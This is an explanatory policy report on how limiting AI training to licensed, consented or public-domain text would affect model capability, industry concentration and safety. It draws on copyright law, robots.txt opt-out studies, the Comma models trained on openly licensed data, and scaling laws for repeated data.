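# Safety consequences of training frontier AI only on licensed and consented data

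## What a consent rule would require of developers

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to write from text that people have written. Most of that text comes from the public web, and developers mostly took it without asking the authors. A consent rule would allow developers to train only on works they have licensed, works whose rightholders have agreed to the use, and works in the public domain, where copyright has expired or never applied. US law does not now impose such a rule, and no developer has trained a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) under one. Developers have trained smaller models, including Comma and GPT-NL, under strict rules. Evidence about how a consent rule would affect safety therefore has to come from these smaller models, experiments, court cases and cost estimates.

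### Where the text goes

Developers first split text into tokens, the units a model processes. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 100,000-word novel comes to roughly 133,000 tokens. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text. When the prediction is off, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections. This repeats over trillions of tokens and produces a base model that has learned a broad range of facts and styles but makes a poor assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

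Post-training then shapes the model's skills and conduct. Developers fine-tune the base model on examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, as judged by human raters or, in mathematics and programming, by an automatic check of the answer. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing time per question. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies pretraining as the stage most sensitive to policies on data access, because it needs so much data.

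That need led developers to the web, where they could collect text cheaply, in bulk and on nearly every subject. Most large web collections derive from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies much of the public web and gives the copies away. Text with clear permission is much scarcer. In *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) assembled the largest collection of openly licensed German text to date from 41 sources. It contains 154.56 billion tokens, about 1.2 million novels' worth but still far short of one trillion. They consider it infeasible to obtain consent from the original writers at web scale, and note that it is often hard even to establish where a page's text came from.

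Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text that a model has written or rewritten. A developer might own all the text it uses to train one model (the student), while the model that wrote this text (the teacher) learned from millions of unlicensed books. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can trace the original rightholders after two or three generations of such training. Whoever drafts a consent rule therefore has to decide how far back the rule applies in the data lineage, which is the record of where training data came from, including what any teacher was trained on.

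### A ladder of rules

Rules on training text differ in how much a developer may take without asking. The table lists five, from loosest to strictest, and applies each to the same three works: a repair guide on a bicycle shop's website, a novel published in 2015, and a post on a cycling forum.

| Rule | The shop's web page | The novel | The forum post |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Usable | Usable, even from a pirate site | Usable, even from a members-only board |
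| Lawful access only | Usable, since the page is open to anyone | Usable from a bought copy, not from a pirated one | Usable if the board is open to the public |
| Opt-out | Usable until the site signals a refusal | Usable from a lawful copy until the rightholder refuses | Usable until a refusal, which in practice usually means one by the forum's operator |
| Openly licensed text only | Usable only if the shop put an open licence on it | Not usable, unless the rightholder released it openly | Usable only if posts on the forum carry an open licence |
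| Opt-in with negotiated licences | Usable once the shop agrees | Usable once the holder of the rights, often the publisher, signs | Usable once the poster agrees, or the operator, if its terms give it that power |

A novel from 1850 would be usable on every row, because its copyright has run out.

European Union law corresponds to the opt-out row. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone, including commercial developers, to copy "lawfully accessible works" for text and data mining unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, quotes the directive's definition of mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information". The EU's Court of Justice is now considering whether training a language model counts. Szpunar, whose office advises the judges before they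 rule, considers the question hypothetical in this case but answers it anyway. According to the court's press release of 3 November, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he concludes that Article 4 permits training as a general rule. His opinion does not bind the court, which has not yet ruled.

Website owners usually refuse consent by adding a line to robots.txt, a plain text file at the root of the site. The format began in 1994 as a guideline with no legal force. The file names crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) and the parts of the site each should not visit. A site owner who objects to AI training can list GPTBot, which is OpenAI's crawler, or CCBot, which is Common Crawl's.

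Robots.txt gives owners limited control. According to *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement, an owner relying on robots.txt alone cannot separate training from search indexing, set a price, or verify that a crawler using the name GPTBot is GPTBot. Compliance is also patchy, and Hutiri and colleagues cite measurements in which crawlers obeyed less often as the instructions grew stricter. Only a website's operator can edit its robots.txt file, so a novelist whose chapters appear on other people's sites cannot use it to restrict crawling there.

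Often a website's owner did not write the file that opts the site out of AI training. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) examined 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share of sites that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. The default settings of platforms and hosting companies accounted for 15% to 78% of those opt-outs, depending on the country. When a platform switched the opt-out on by default, it covered 60% to 95% of the platform's sites, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves.

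Hardly any site owners change the default, which matters more than any legal detail in choosing between opt-out and opt-in. An owner who does nothing leaves the page available under opt-out but withholds it under opt-in. Lawenda's counts understate the text that opt-outs remove, because popular sites refused 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked ones and lists drawn from Common Crawl miss many of the sites that block its crawler. But even in a random sample of Slovak domains, which avoids that omission, only 4.30% of reachable sites opted out.

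The United States does not fit neatly into any row. Developers there rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. A judge decides afterwards whether a particular use qualifies. Two lower courts had accepted the defence for AI training by July 2025 (Verfassungsblog, 2025), but the question is far from settled. *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026) put the number of copyright suits against AI companies at over 100 by June 2026, most of which depend on fair use. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reported eight new suits that month.

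Openly licensed text is text whose owner has given everyone permission in advance to use, change and share it for any purpose. Gienapp and colleagues accepted licences that require crediting the author or keeping the same terms when passing the text on. They rejected every licence limited to non-commercial use or to research, so a blog that anyone may copy non-commercially would not qualify. Almost half of the tokens in their dataset are news, mostly from historical newspaper archives.

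Under opt-in, a developer may use a work only after the rightholder agrees, and for valuable works this usually means negotiating a paid licence. There is already a market for these licences. The Copyright Alliance, a rightholders' lobby, keeps a page called *AI Licensing* (2025) that lists existing deals, including collective licences, in which one body licenses the works of many owners at once. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief paid for by Meta, lists the need to license every piece of content among the major barriers to AI development.

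A developer could satisfy the consent rule, as defined here, with open licences, negotiated licences or both. A stricter version would require consent specifically for AI training, so many open licences would not be enough.

### When a licence is not consent

A licence is legal permission from whoever holds the rights to a work. Consent, in the ordinary sense, is agreement by the person who made the work, given with some idea of what will happen to it. The two often coincide, as when an illustrator who owns the rights to her drawings signs a contract with a developer.

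A licence does not always show that an author consented to AI training, most simply because the author may have granted it years before today's models existed. Creative Commons, whose open licences are the most widely used, published its first set in 2002, twenty years before ChatGPT. Someone who edited Wikipedia in 2010 agreed that anyone could reuse the text for any purpose, including commercially, which covers training. We cannot know whether that editor would have agreed to training if someone had been able to describe it in 2010, and a developer relying on the licence does not need to know.

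Ownership is another cause. Rights lapse, pass to heirs or change hands in a sale. They can also be split, as in Hutiri and colleagues' example of a music track in which several singers, a songwriter, a producer and sound engineers may all have a share. In journalism, the publisher commonly holds the rights and can license twenty years of a reporter's articles without asking the reporter. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, written by copyright scholars about the case in which Szpunar advised, warns that Europe could develop a licensing economy without resolving creator consent or how revenues are divided.

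Many platforms hold first-party data, which they collect from their own users and keep under their terms of service. If those terms allow AI training, the company has permission on paper. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) describes this as consent that users purportedly give, often unaware of what they have agreed to, because the details are in long legal documents. The German Commons contains a milder case. It includes nearly a million reader comments from the website of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*. Researchers collected and openly licensed the comments in collaboration with the newspaper, which is different from getting each commenter's agreement.

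Asking each writer for consent is possible on a small scale. For *FicSim* (2025), a dataset of fan fiction, researchers wrote to every author individually, explained the project, offered a consent form and let authors withdraw at any time, although the site hosting the stories already permitted academic collection of their metadata. Withdrawal is hard to carry over to pretraining. A researcher can delete a story from a dataset, but Hutiri and colleagues consider opting out ineffective once a model has trained on the story.

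### What the public and practitioners think

Loakman and Lin asked people whether AI companies should be able to train on publicly available data, such as social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". They received 336 responses and removed those from self-described specialists who reported too little knowledge of the field, leaving 76 from practitioners in universities and industry and 212 from members of the public.

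| Training on public data without explicit consent | Practitioners (76) | Public (212) |
|---|---|---|
| Against | 64% | 90% |
| In favour | 31% | 4% |

The size of the practitioners' majority is surprising, because their work is easier when nobody has to ask for consent. But the percentages deserve little weight. Loakman and Lin used a convenience sample, recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange site. Most respondents were European, and 30% of the "public" worked in technology. The responses date from 2025. The question also included no trade-offs, and a person can object to training without consent and still prefer it to a weaker or more expensive product.

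Other surveys and consultations have found similar opposition, but their respondents were also self-selected. *FicSim* cites a 2023 survey by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, in which 96% of authors opposed training on their work without explicit consent. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that 88% of respondents to a UK government consultation on copyright and AI chose the option of requiring licences for training in all cases. Respondents to such consultations tend to hold copyrights. It seems safe to say that a majority dislikes the present practice, but nobody has measured how many would accept the drawbacks of a consent rule.

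### Four routes to safety

A consent rule could affect AI safety in four ways, although copyright law was written to protect authors, without AI safety in mind. First, it could affect how fast capabilities advance, which depends partly on how much text developers can obtain and what they pay for it. Second, it could affect how models behave, since a model trained on different text, or largely on the output of other models, may act differently. Third, it could affect how concentrated the industry is, because companies differ widely in their cash and in the first-party data they already hold. Fourth, it could affect oversight, because developers who need permission for every work have to keep records of what went into the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current transparency about training data as limited and inconsistent.

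## Comma: a model trained only on openly licensed text

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Comma v0.1-1T was trained on 1 trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on 2 trillion. Each has 7 billion parameters, the connection strengths that training adjusts. The models are a fairly direct test of the cheapest way to satisfy a consent rule, in which a developer pays nobody and uses only text that owners have already given away.

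### Building the Common Pile

The training text came from the Common Pile, a 7.6-terabyte collection from 30 sources, most of which the team gathered in late 2024. It includes research papers, program code, US patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, books published before 1929, Wikipedia, StackExchange's question-and-answer sites and transcripts of YouTube videos. The team accepted a licence only if it met the Open Definition, a published standard under which open licences must allow commercial use and altered versions.

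Checking the licences was harder than choosing the standard, because people often put open licences on things they do not own. Kandpal and colleagues call this licence laundering, and because of it they left out some large, convenient sources, including OpenAlex (a catalogue of scientific papers with unreliable licence data), an existing set of openly licensed YouTube transcripts and a dataset of posts from the forum Hacker News. For video, they picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million of their videos. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers. A marker may apply only to one photograph on a page, so they inspected the 1,000 largest domains themselves and kept 537.

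They also did not count a licence that covers only a collection as permission to use its contents. FineWeb, a popular dataset of filtered web text, has an open licence, but it covers only the compilation. Each page's copyright stays with its author, so the licence does not permit developers to copy the pages.

The team excluded text written by language models because it is unsettled whether a person may put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. This cautious rule only partly solves the lineage problem. Web pages and code comments from 2023 and 2024 may contain chatbot text that licence markers don't identify, and the video transcripts were produced by a speech-recognition model. Kandpal and colleagues also concede that some wrongly licensed material probably got into the dataset.

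The 7.6-terabyte total overstates how much usable text there is. Program code makes up 63% of it, and the team discarded about 95% of that code, keeping only well-documented files in 15 programming languages. After the team also removed duplicates, badly scanned pages and toxic text, 1,838 gigabytes remained. At about 4 gigabytes per billion tokens, the ratio in the team's own figures, that is roughly 460 billion tokens, less than half of what even the smaller training run needed.

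The team filled the gap by repeating some of the text. They trained a small model on each large source separately, found that the biggest sources were often not the best, and set each source's share of the training data by hand. Patents made up 36% of the filtered text but 4% of Comma's training data. That data contained six copies of most of the sources the team rated highly, including StackExchange, Wikipedia and one large set of research papers.

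### Stricter and looser collections

Two other projects had defined "open" differently. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) contains about 2 trillion tokens in many languages, 57% of them in the public domain. Books and periodicals, largely from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, make up 44% of the tokens, and web text makes up under 4%. Common Corpus also includes papers found through OpenAlex, a source the Common Pile team rejected.

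Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, were much stricter. They accepted a document if it had never had copyright (most US federal documents have none), if it had since entered the public domain, or if its licence left a developer practically unencumbered. They judged that Wikipedia's share-alike licence fails this last test because, in their reading, it would force a developer to release the resulting model on the same terms and to credit sources in a way no model can. They asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and it answered that a general notice to customers would not be enough. The collection is almost entirely government and legal documents and includes a snapshot of 580 billion tokens ready for training.

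Bommarito and colleagues also report finding a significant amount of copyrighted or restrictively licensed material in Common Corpus after only a cursory look. If they are right about share-alike licences, Comma has a problem too, because StackExchange and Wikimedia text, both under such licences, supplied 22% of the tokens in its main training mixture. If a consent rule required "openly licensed" data without defining the term, the courts would have to decide what qualifies.

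### The same small model on rival datasets

To compare the quality of the datasets, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. Three of the comparison datasets aim to contain only open text: Common Corpus, KL3M and the older Open License Corpus. The other three, the Pile, OSCAR and FineWeb, contain unlicensed text. Only the data varied, so differences in the models' scores come mainly from the text.

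All seven tests are multiple-choice. ARC has school science questions, and MMLU has exam questions from dozens of subjects. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and in PIQA it picks the sensible way to do a physical task.

| Training data | Open text only? | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | Yes | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 34.2 |
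| Open License Corpus | Mostly | 33.1 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 35.3 |
| Common Corpus | Yes, by its own standard | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 35.7 |
| The Pile | No | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 38.0 |
| Comma's filtered dataset | Yes | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 39.2 |
| OSCAR | No | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 39.4 |
| FineWeb | No | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 42.4 |

(The averages here are recalculated from the seven individual scores. Those printed in the paper run 1.3 to 2 points higher, apparently because they still include an eighth test that its text describes as dropped.)

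Comma's dataset beat every other open collection on all seven tests. FineWeb, which reflects current practice in filtering web text, beat Comma's by 3.2 points on average. Nearly three quarters of that gap comes from HellaSwag and PIQA. Kandpal and colleagues point to other research in which HellaSwag scores depended most on text such as personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports. People write plenty of this and seldom put an open licence on it. (Its absence may affect a model's conduct as well as its scores.)

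Some of these results deserve less weight than others. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so Comma's 0.4-point lead over FineWeb there is negligible. The tests are in English, which puts the multilingual Common Corpus at a disadvantage. KL3M came last, but it has both a strict rule and a narrow range of genres, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The 28 billion training tokens are only about 6% of Comma's filtered dataset, so the experiment tested data quality but barely tested the effect of scarcity.

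### Comma against Llama

The larger experiment compared the two Comma models with 7-billion-parameter models that were trained on the same number of tokens but used unlicensed text. Llama 1 and Llama 2 are Meta's models from 2023. HumanEval and MBPP test whether a model can write short programs, and a model passes a task if any of ten attempts works.

| Model | Tokens read | ARC (harder set) | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | HumanEval | Average, all 11 tests | Average without the 2 coding tests |
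|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPJ-INCITE | 1 trillion | 42.8 | 27.8 | 70.3 | 76.0 | 11.1 | 48.6 | 56.4 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 44.5 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| StableLM | 1 trillion | 50.8 | 45.2 | 75.6 | 77.0 | 23.1 | 54.0 | 59.9 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 46.5 | 30.2 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 27.3 | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 44.5 | 40.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 27.6 | 54.5 | 59.8 |
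| **Comma-1T** | 1 trillion | 52.8 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 36.5 | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| OLMo Twin | 2 trillion | 45.2 | 28.2 | 73.4 | 77.9 | 18.2 | 51.6 | 58.0 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 26.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| **Comma-2T** | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 44.2 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 49.5 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 43.1 | 58.8 | 62.2 |

Comma-1T has the highest average in its group, and Comma-2T has the second highest in its own. This is an achievement, since many people had assumed that open text could not produce a competitive model. But both rankings depend on the two coding tests. Without them, Comma-1T drops from first to fifth of six, a point behind Llama 1, and Comma-2T drops below Llama 2. On HellaSwag, both Comma models trail every rival by at least 7 points.

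Small differences in the table mean little. Kandpal and colleagues repeated the 1-trillion-token run with a different batch size and the sources in a different order. The average barely moved, but scores on the harder ARC questions ranged from 45.2 to 50.8. Comma-1T's lead of 0.2 points over OpenLLaMA is therefore a tie. Comma-2T's surprising fall on ARC, from 52.8 to 45.8, may also be partly noise.

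The small models trained on open text scored 3.2 points below those trained on FineWeb, while the large ones roughly matched models trained on unlicensed text. Different baselines explain much of the discrepancy. The large models were compared with Llama 1 and its contemporaries, which learned from web text filtered by the methods of 2023 or so and varied in design and training recipe. The small experiment included a modern web dataset and held everything but the data constant. It is therefore the better guide to how much performance a developer would give up at an equal budget, though nobody has repeated it at 7 billion parameters.

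Comma's strengths follow from what people choose to license openly. Programmers have a long tradition of sharing code, and many research funders require open access to papers, so open text is rich in both. A consent rule would therefore probably weaken programming and scientific knowledge less than everyday common sense. Medicine and biology are the two largest subjects in the main set of research papers. Comma itself is far too weak to help an attacker much, but it gives little reason to hope that a consent rule would keep knowledge useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons out of models.

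### Where 36 trillion tokens would come from

For reference, Kandpal and colleagues included Qwen3 8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about the same number of parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens. It averaged 71.3 on the eleven tests, against 57.4 for Comma-2T. It scored 77.0 against 49.8 on MMLU and 94.5 against 44.2 on HumanEval. Qwen3 8B dates from April 2025 and was small even then, so Comma is much further behind today's frontier models.

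More text only partly explains the 14-point gap. The computation needed for training grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so Alibaba used roughly 20 times as much for Qwen3 8B as the Comma team used for Comma-2T. Alibaba also had newer methods. Kandpal and colleagues warn against comparing the models directly. An outsider cannot tell how much of the gap a richer developer could close with the same open text.

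A developer that trained only on openly licensed text would soon run short of it. According to Langlais and colleagues, the latest models with published figures were trained on between 14 and 36 trillion tokens. Reaching 36 trillion would take 18 passes through Common Corpus, which has 2 trillion tokens, or 78 passes through Comma's filtered dataset. Comma-2T's training already included 16 passes through some sources, with 12 in the main phase and 4 in a final phase on selected text.

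Newer open collections help mainly with languages other than English. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) offers about 520 billion tokens, but much of this comes from existing sets such as Common Corpus, and only 36 billion tokens, all Dutch, are in no other training collection. Adding that Dutch text, the German Commons of Gienapp and colleagues and Comma's filtered dataset to Common Corpus gives at most 2.65 trillion tokens, a total that counts overlapping text more than once. A 36-trillion-token training run would still need nearly 14 passes over this data.

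About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, which implies that the supply of openly licensed text doubled in roughly five years. At that pace, it would take about two decades to grow from 2 trillion tokens to 36 trillion. Langlais and colleagues think that existing open material is also badly under-collected, because much of it sits in large PDF archives that web crawlers mostly miss. They still describe Common Corpus as large enough, for now, only for small models.

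Results from their own models support this. The larger model, with 1.2 billion parameters, nearly matched Google's Gemma 3 1B on a test of grammar in many languages (79.7% against 79.9%). On two tests of common-sense reasoning where guessing would score 50%, it scored 52.6% and 54.1%, while Gemma scored about 59% on each.

Developers could also buy text under a consent rule, so openly licensed text is the minimum they would have. A developer who cannot or will not buy enough needs to know how much a model gains from training on the same text again.

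### Reading the same text again

Researchers describe the effect of more data with scaling laws, formulas fitted to many small training runs and then used to forecast large ones. The standard form, known as the Chinchilla law, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the runs, including E, the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The law assumes that every token is new.

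Muennighoff and colleagues relaxed that assumption in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), they found that up to about four passes over the same text do almost no harm compared with new text, that useful gains continue to about 16 passes, and that gains end at about 40. Their law replaces D with "effective data", in which each further pass counts for less than the one before. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that this puts a ceiling on effective data, however many passes are made.

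By this rule, four passes over 2 trillion open tokens would be worth nearly 8 trillion new tokens. Later passes would add more, up to a ceiling that is a fixed multiple of the dataset's size, however large the model.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested whether it really is fixed. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion new tokens, then added repeated text and measured how many new tokens each repeated one was worth. Their formula for effective data is

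D_eff = D × (1 + R\*(1 − e^(−r/R\*)))

Here r is the number of extra passes, and R\* limits how much repetition can help. If R\* is 3, for example, endless repetition can make the dataset count as at most four times its size. Qin and colleagues found that R\* shrinks as the model grows and as the supply of new text per parameter increases. Larger models therefore benefit less from repetition, and the benefit runs out sooner. Extrapolating from their results, they conclude that the four-pass rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 new tokens per parameter.

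The formula fitted by Qin and colleagues gives an R\* of about 0.5 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text. Eighteen passes over Common Corpus would then be equivalent to training on about 3 trillion new tokens, a twelfth of what Qwen3 8B was trained on. This estimate is rough because the model is 13 times larger than any that Qin and colleagues trained, and the uncertainty in their exponents is wide.

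Comma-2T's results suggest the figure may be too low. For a model of its size with 460 billion distinct tokens, the same formula implies that doubling the training run from 1 to 2 trillion tokens is like adding only about 100 billion new ones. Yet the MMLU score rose by 7.4 points and the overall average by 2.7. This evidence is weak because the team changed other training settings between the two runs, and test scores don't directly measure loss.

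Other researchers have tried to get more from each pass over the data. A consent rule could leave a rich developer with a fixed stock of text and computation to spare, a situation that *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) calls "data-constrained, compute-rich". Kim, Kotha and colleagues simulated this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), using only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard methods, too many passes made the models fit the quirks of the training text and predict new text less well. The 2023 scaling law does not account for this, and Muennighoff and colleagues had left most such runs out when fitting it.

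Kim and colleagues found two remedies. They made weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's connection strengths small, up to 30 times stronger than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the loss they reached by combining the two. Running several models at once takes a lot of computing power, but a single small model trained to imitate eight kept 83% of the benefit. In a separate test on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the default did with 73 billion.

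If the factor of five held at full scale, a developer with 2 trillion open tokens would be about as well placed as one using ordinary methods with 10 trillion. By the 2023 rule, four passes over 10 trillion tokens would be worth close to 40 trillion new ones, which would end the shortage. That calculation depends on two favourable results holding together, and Kim and colleagues' main experiments used a ten-thousandth as much text as Common Corpus contains. Their scaling laws predict that the gain persists with more data, but nobody has tested this anywhere near 2 trillion tokens.

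For a model like Qwen3 8B, the effective size of today's open text could be from about 3 trillion tokens to more than 36 trillion. A consent rule would severely and lastingly handicap developers if the low estimate is right, but would mostly raise their computing costs if the high one is. The low estimate seems more accurate for the methods developers use now, since it comes from larger experiments and needs fewer assumptions. A consent rule would change this by giving the richest laboratories a strong reason to improve methods they have needed less until now.

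The Comma experiments also did not test the effect of post-training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming might make up for some of what a weaker base model lacks, and it needs far less human prose than pretraining does.

### Licence filtering in fine-tuning

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, October 2026), a smaller study, looked at the effect of licence filtering after pretraining. Li fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a relative of Qwen3 8B, to read reports of medical trials and decide whether a treatment, relative to a given comparison, had significantly increased a given outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. All the training articles were free to read online, but only 1,431 of the 2,657 had licences that met Li's standard, which, like KL3M's, excludes share-alike terms.

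Li trained the same configuration on the full and filtered datasets and tested both models on 1,218 questions. The full-data model answered 94.1% correctly. The filtered-data model was 1.2 percentage points less accurate (95% interval 0.3 to 2.1), so the loss is small but probably real. Li detected no difference in calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For a reviewer deciding which answers to check by hand, this may matter more than the lost accuracy.

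The filter also removed 46% of the training articles, and a model usually does worse with about half as many examples, whatever their licences. Li did not train a version on 1,431 articles chosen at random from the full set, which would have separated the effect of the licences from the effect of having less data. A developer bound by a consent rule would face both effects, so the combined figure is still informative for this task.

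Both versions started from Qwen3-4B, whose pretraining text Alibaba has not published, and inherited its general command of English and medicine before they were trained on any licensed articles. The 1.2-point difference therefore does not measure how much a consent rule would reduce performance. A consent rule that covered pretraining would exclude Qwen3-4B unless Alibaba could show permission for all of its pretraining text.

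## Apertus and the measured cost of respecting opt-outs

An opt-out rule is milder than the rule Comma's developers followed, since a developer loses only the pages whose owners have objected. Researchers at EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, measured this loss in a controlled experiment and then trained a large model, Apertus, under the opt-out rule.

### How much text has closed

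Many websites began blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tracked monthly robots.txt files from 2016 to March 2025 for the sites whose opt-outs removed the most documents. Some of these sites blocked the crawler of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as early as 2021. Blocks on OpenAI's crawler appeared in mid-2023, and by mid-2024 the sites were also blocking several other large companies. In *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, Chang and He (2025) also found a growing number of explicit bans, and they add that it remains unclear whether a developer who ignores the file is legally liable.

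*Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research collective, is the standard history of these closures. The share of text lost is still modest. Fan and colleagues put the loss in April 2024 at 5–7% of tokens in three widely used web datasets. Their own figure for January 2025 is 8%, but it comes from a different dataset, so the two numbers don't establish a trend. The 8% figure may well be out of date, and Lawenda's more recent counts, from October 2026, cover sites, not tokens.

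### The data compliance gap

The data compliance gap is the score of a model trained on all the data minus the score of the same model trained without the opted-out data. A positive gap means that respecting opt-outs lowers the model's score. For a given dataset, the gap varies with the test, the model's size and design, and how long the model trains.

Fan and colleagues measured the effect of respecting opt-outs in two ways. The exact method is to train two models from scratch, one with the opted-out text and one without it, and compare them. This is expensive because every comparison takes two full training runs. The cheaper method runs the long first part of pretraining only once, on the filtered data. The researchers copy the model just before the cooldown, the last part of pretraining, in which developers gradually shrink the adjustments made to the model. They then add some of the opted-out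 text to the training data for one copy only. The result is an approximation, because a model trained on a text only at the end may learn more or less from it than one trained on it throughout.

The experiment used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages drawn from Common Crawl. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt when it copies a page, but it keeps pages whose owners object later. The team therefore removed every site that, in January 2025, blocked any of about a dozen AI crawlers. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of the original data and another on 100 billion tokens of the filtered data. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which made up about another 4% of the tokens, to simulate an opt-out by the whole news industry.

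| Training data | ARC (harder set) | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | CommonsenseQA | WinoGrande | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 34.1 | 32.0 | 42.0 | 71.5 | 20.8 | 52.2 | 42.5 |
| Without opted-out sites | 32.8 | 32.0 | 42.0 | 71.0 | 20.2 | 57.5 | 42.8 |
| Without opted-out sites or news | 35.1 | 31.8 | 42.0 | 70.6 | 20.6 | 55.2 | 42.6 |

(The ten scores printed for the third model actually average just under 42.8.)

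The filtered model's overall lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, where the model picks which of two nouns a pronoun refers to and guessing scores 50%. On the other nine tests, it averaged 41.1, against 41.4 for the unfiltered model. Both the overall lead and this deficit are small enough to be noise, so the experiment does not appear to show a gap in general knowledge.

Some of the tests could hardly have detected a loss in performance from respecting opt-outs, because the models scored about what they would have by guessing. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers to each question, all three models scored about 20%.

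### Where a gap appeared

The models differed more on Pinocchio, a set of factual questions sorted by type. The filtered model did worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on claims deliberately altered to fool a language model. The second weakness matters for safety as well as accuracy. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and biomedical sites, which often block crawlers, are rich in tables, and that newspaper articles help a model recognise false claims. They did not test either explanation directly. Surprisingly, removing all news sites did not lower scores for political claims or for facts that change over time.

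Medicine was the other weak area. Using the cheaper method, the team restored text from three groups of blocked sites, one group at a time. After a training run of 1.7 trillion tokens, restoring the medical sites raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on Pinocchio's health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. Restoring the news sites or the mathematics and science sites made less difference to either score.

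This could be because medical text is hard to replace, or because there was more of it. The nine medical sites, which include WebMD and the publisher BioMed Central, contained about 10 billion tokens. The news group contained about 1 billion and the mathematics and science group about 1.4 billion. The team added each group in its natural proportion, so the medical model received by far the most added data.

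A consent rule might close some of this gap. BioMed Central publishes its articles under open licences, so a developer could use them under the consent rule even though the site blocks AI crawlers. StackExchange is also among the blocked sites, yet it was one of Comma's most important sources. An opt-out filter and a licence filter remove different text, and the licence filter is not always stricter.

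### Why the gap was small, and why it might grow

Popular articles are copied across the web, so filtering out sites that block crawlers can leave copies behind. The team searched FineWeb-Edu for runs of 50 words or word fragments that also appear in *New York Times* articles. They appeared in 0.354% of documents before filtering and 0.267% afterwards, so removing the newspaper's own site and the others that block crawlers reduced the overlap by only a quarter. One remaining document was a *Times* article about a quantum computer, republished on a personal site whose owner had not blocked crawlers. A consent rule would require the newspaper's permission for that copy too, so a developer who enforced the rule properly would lose more data than this experiment removed.

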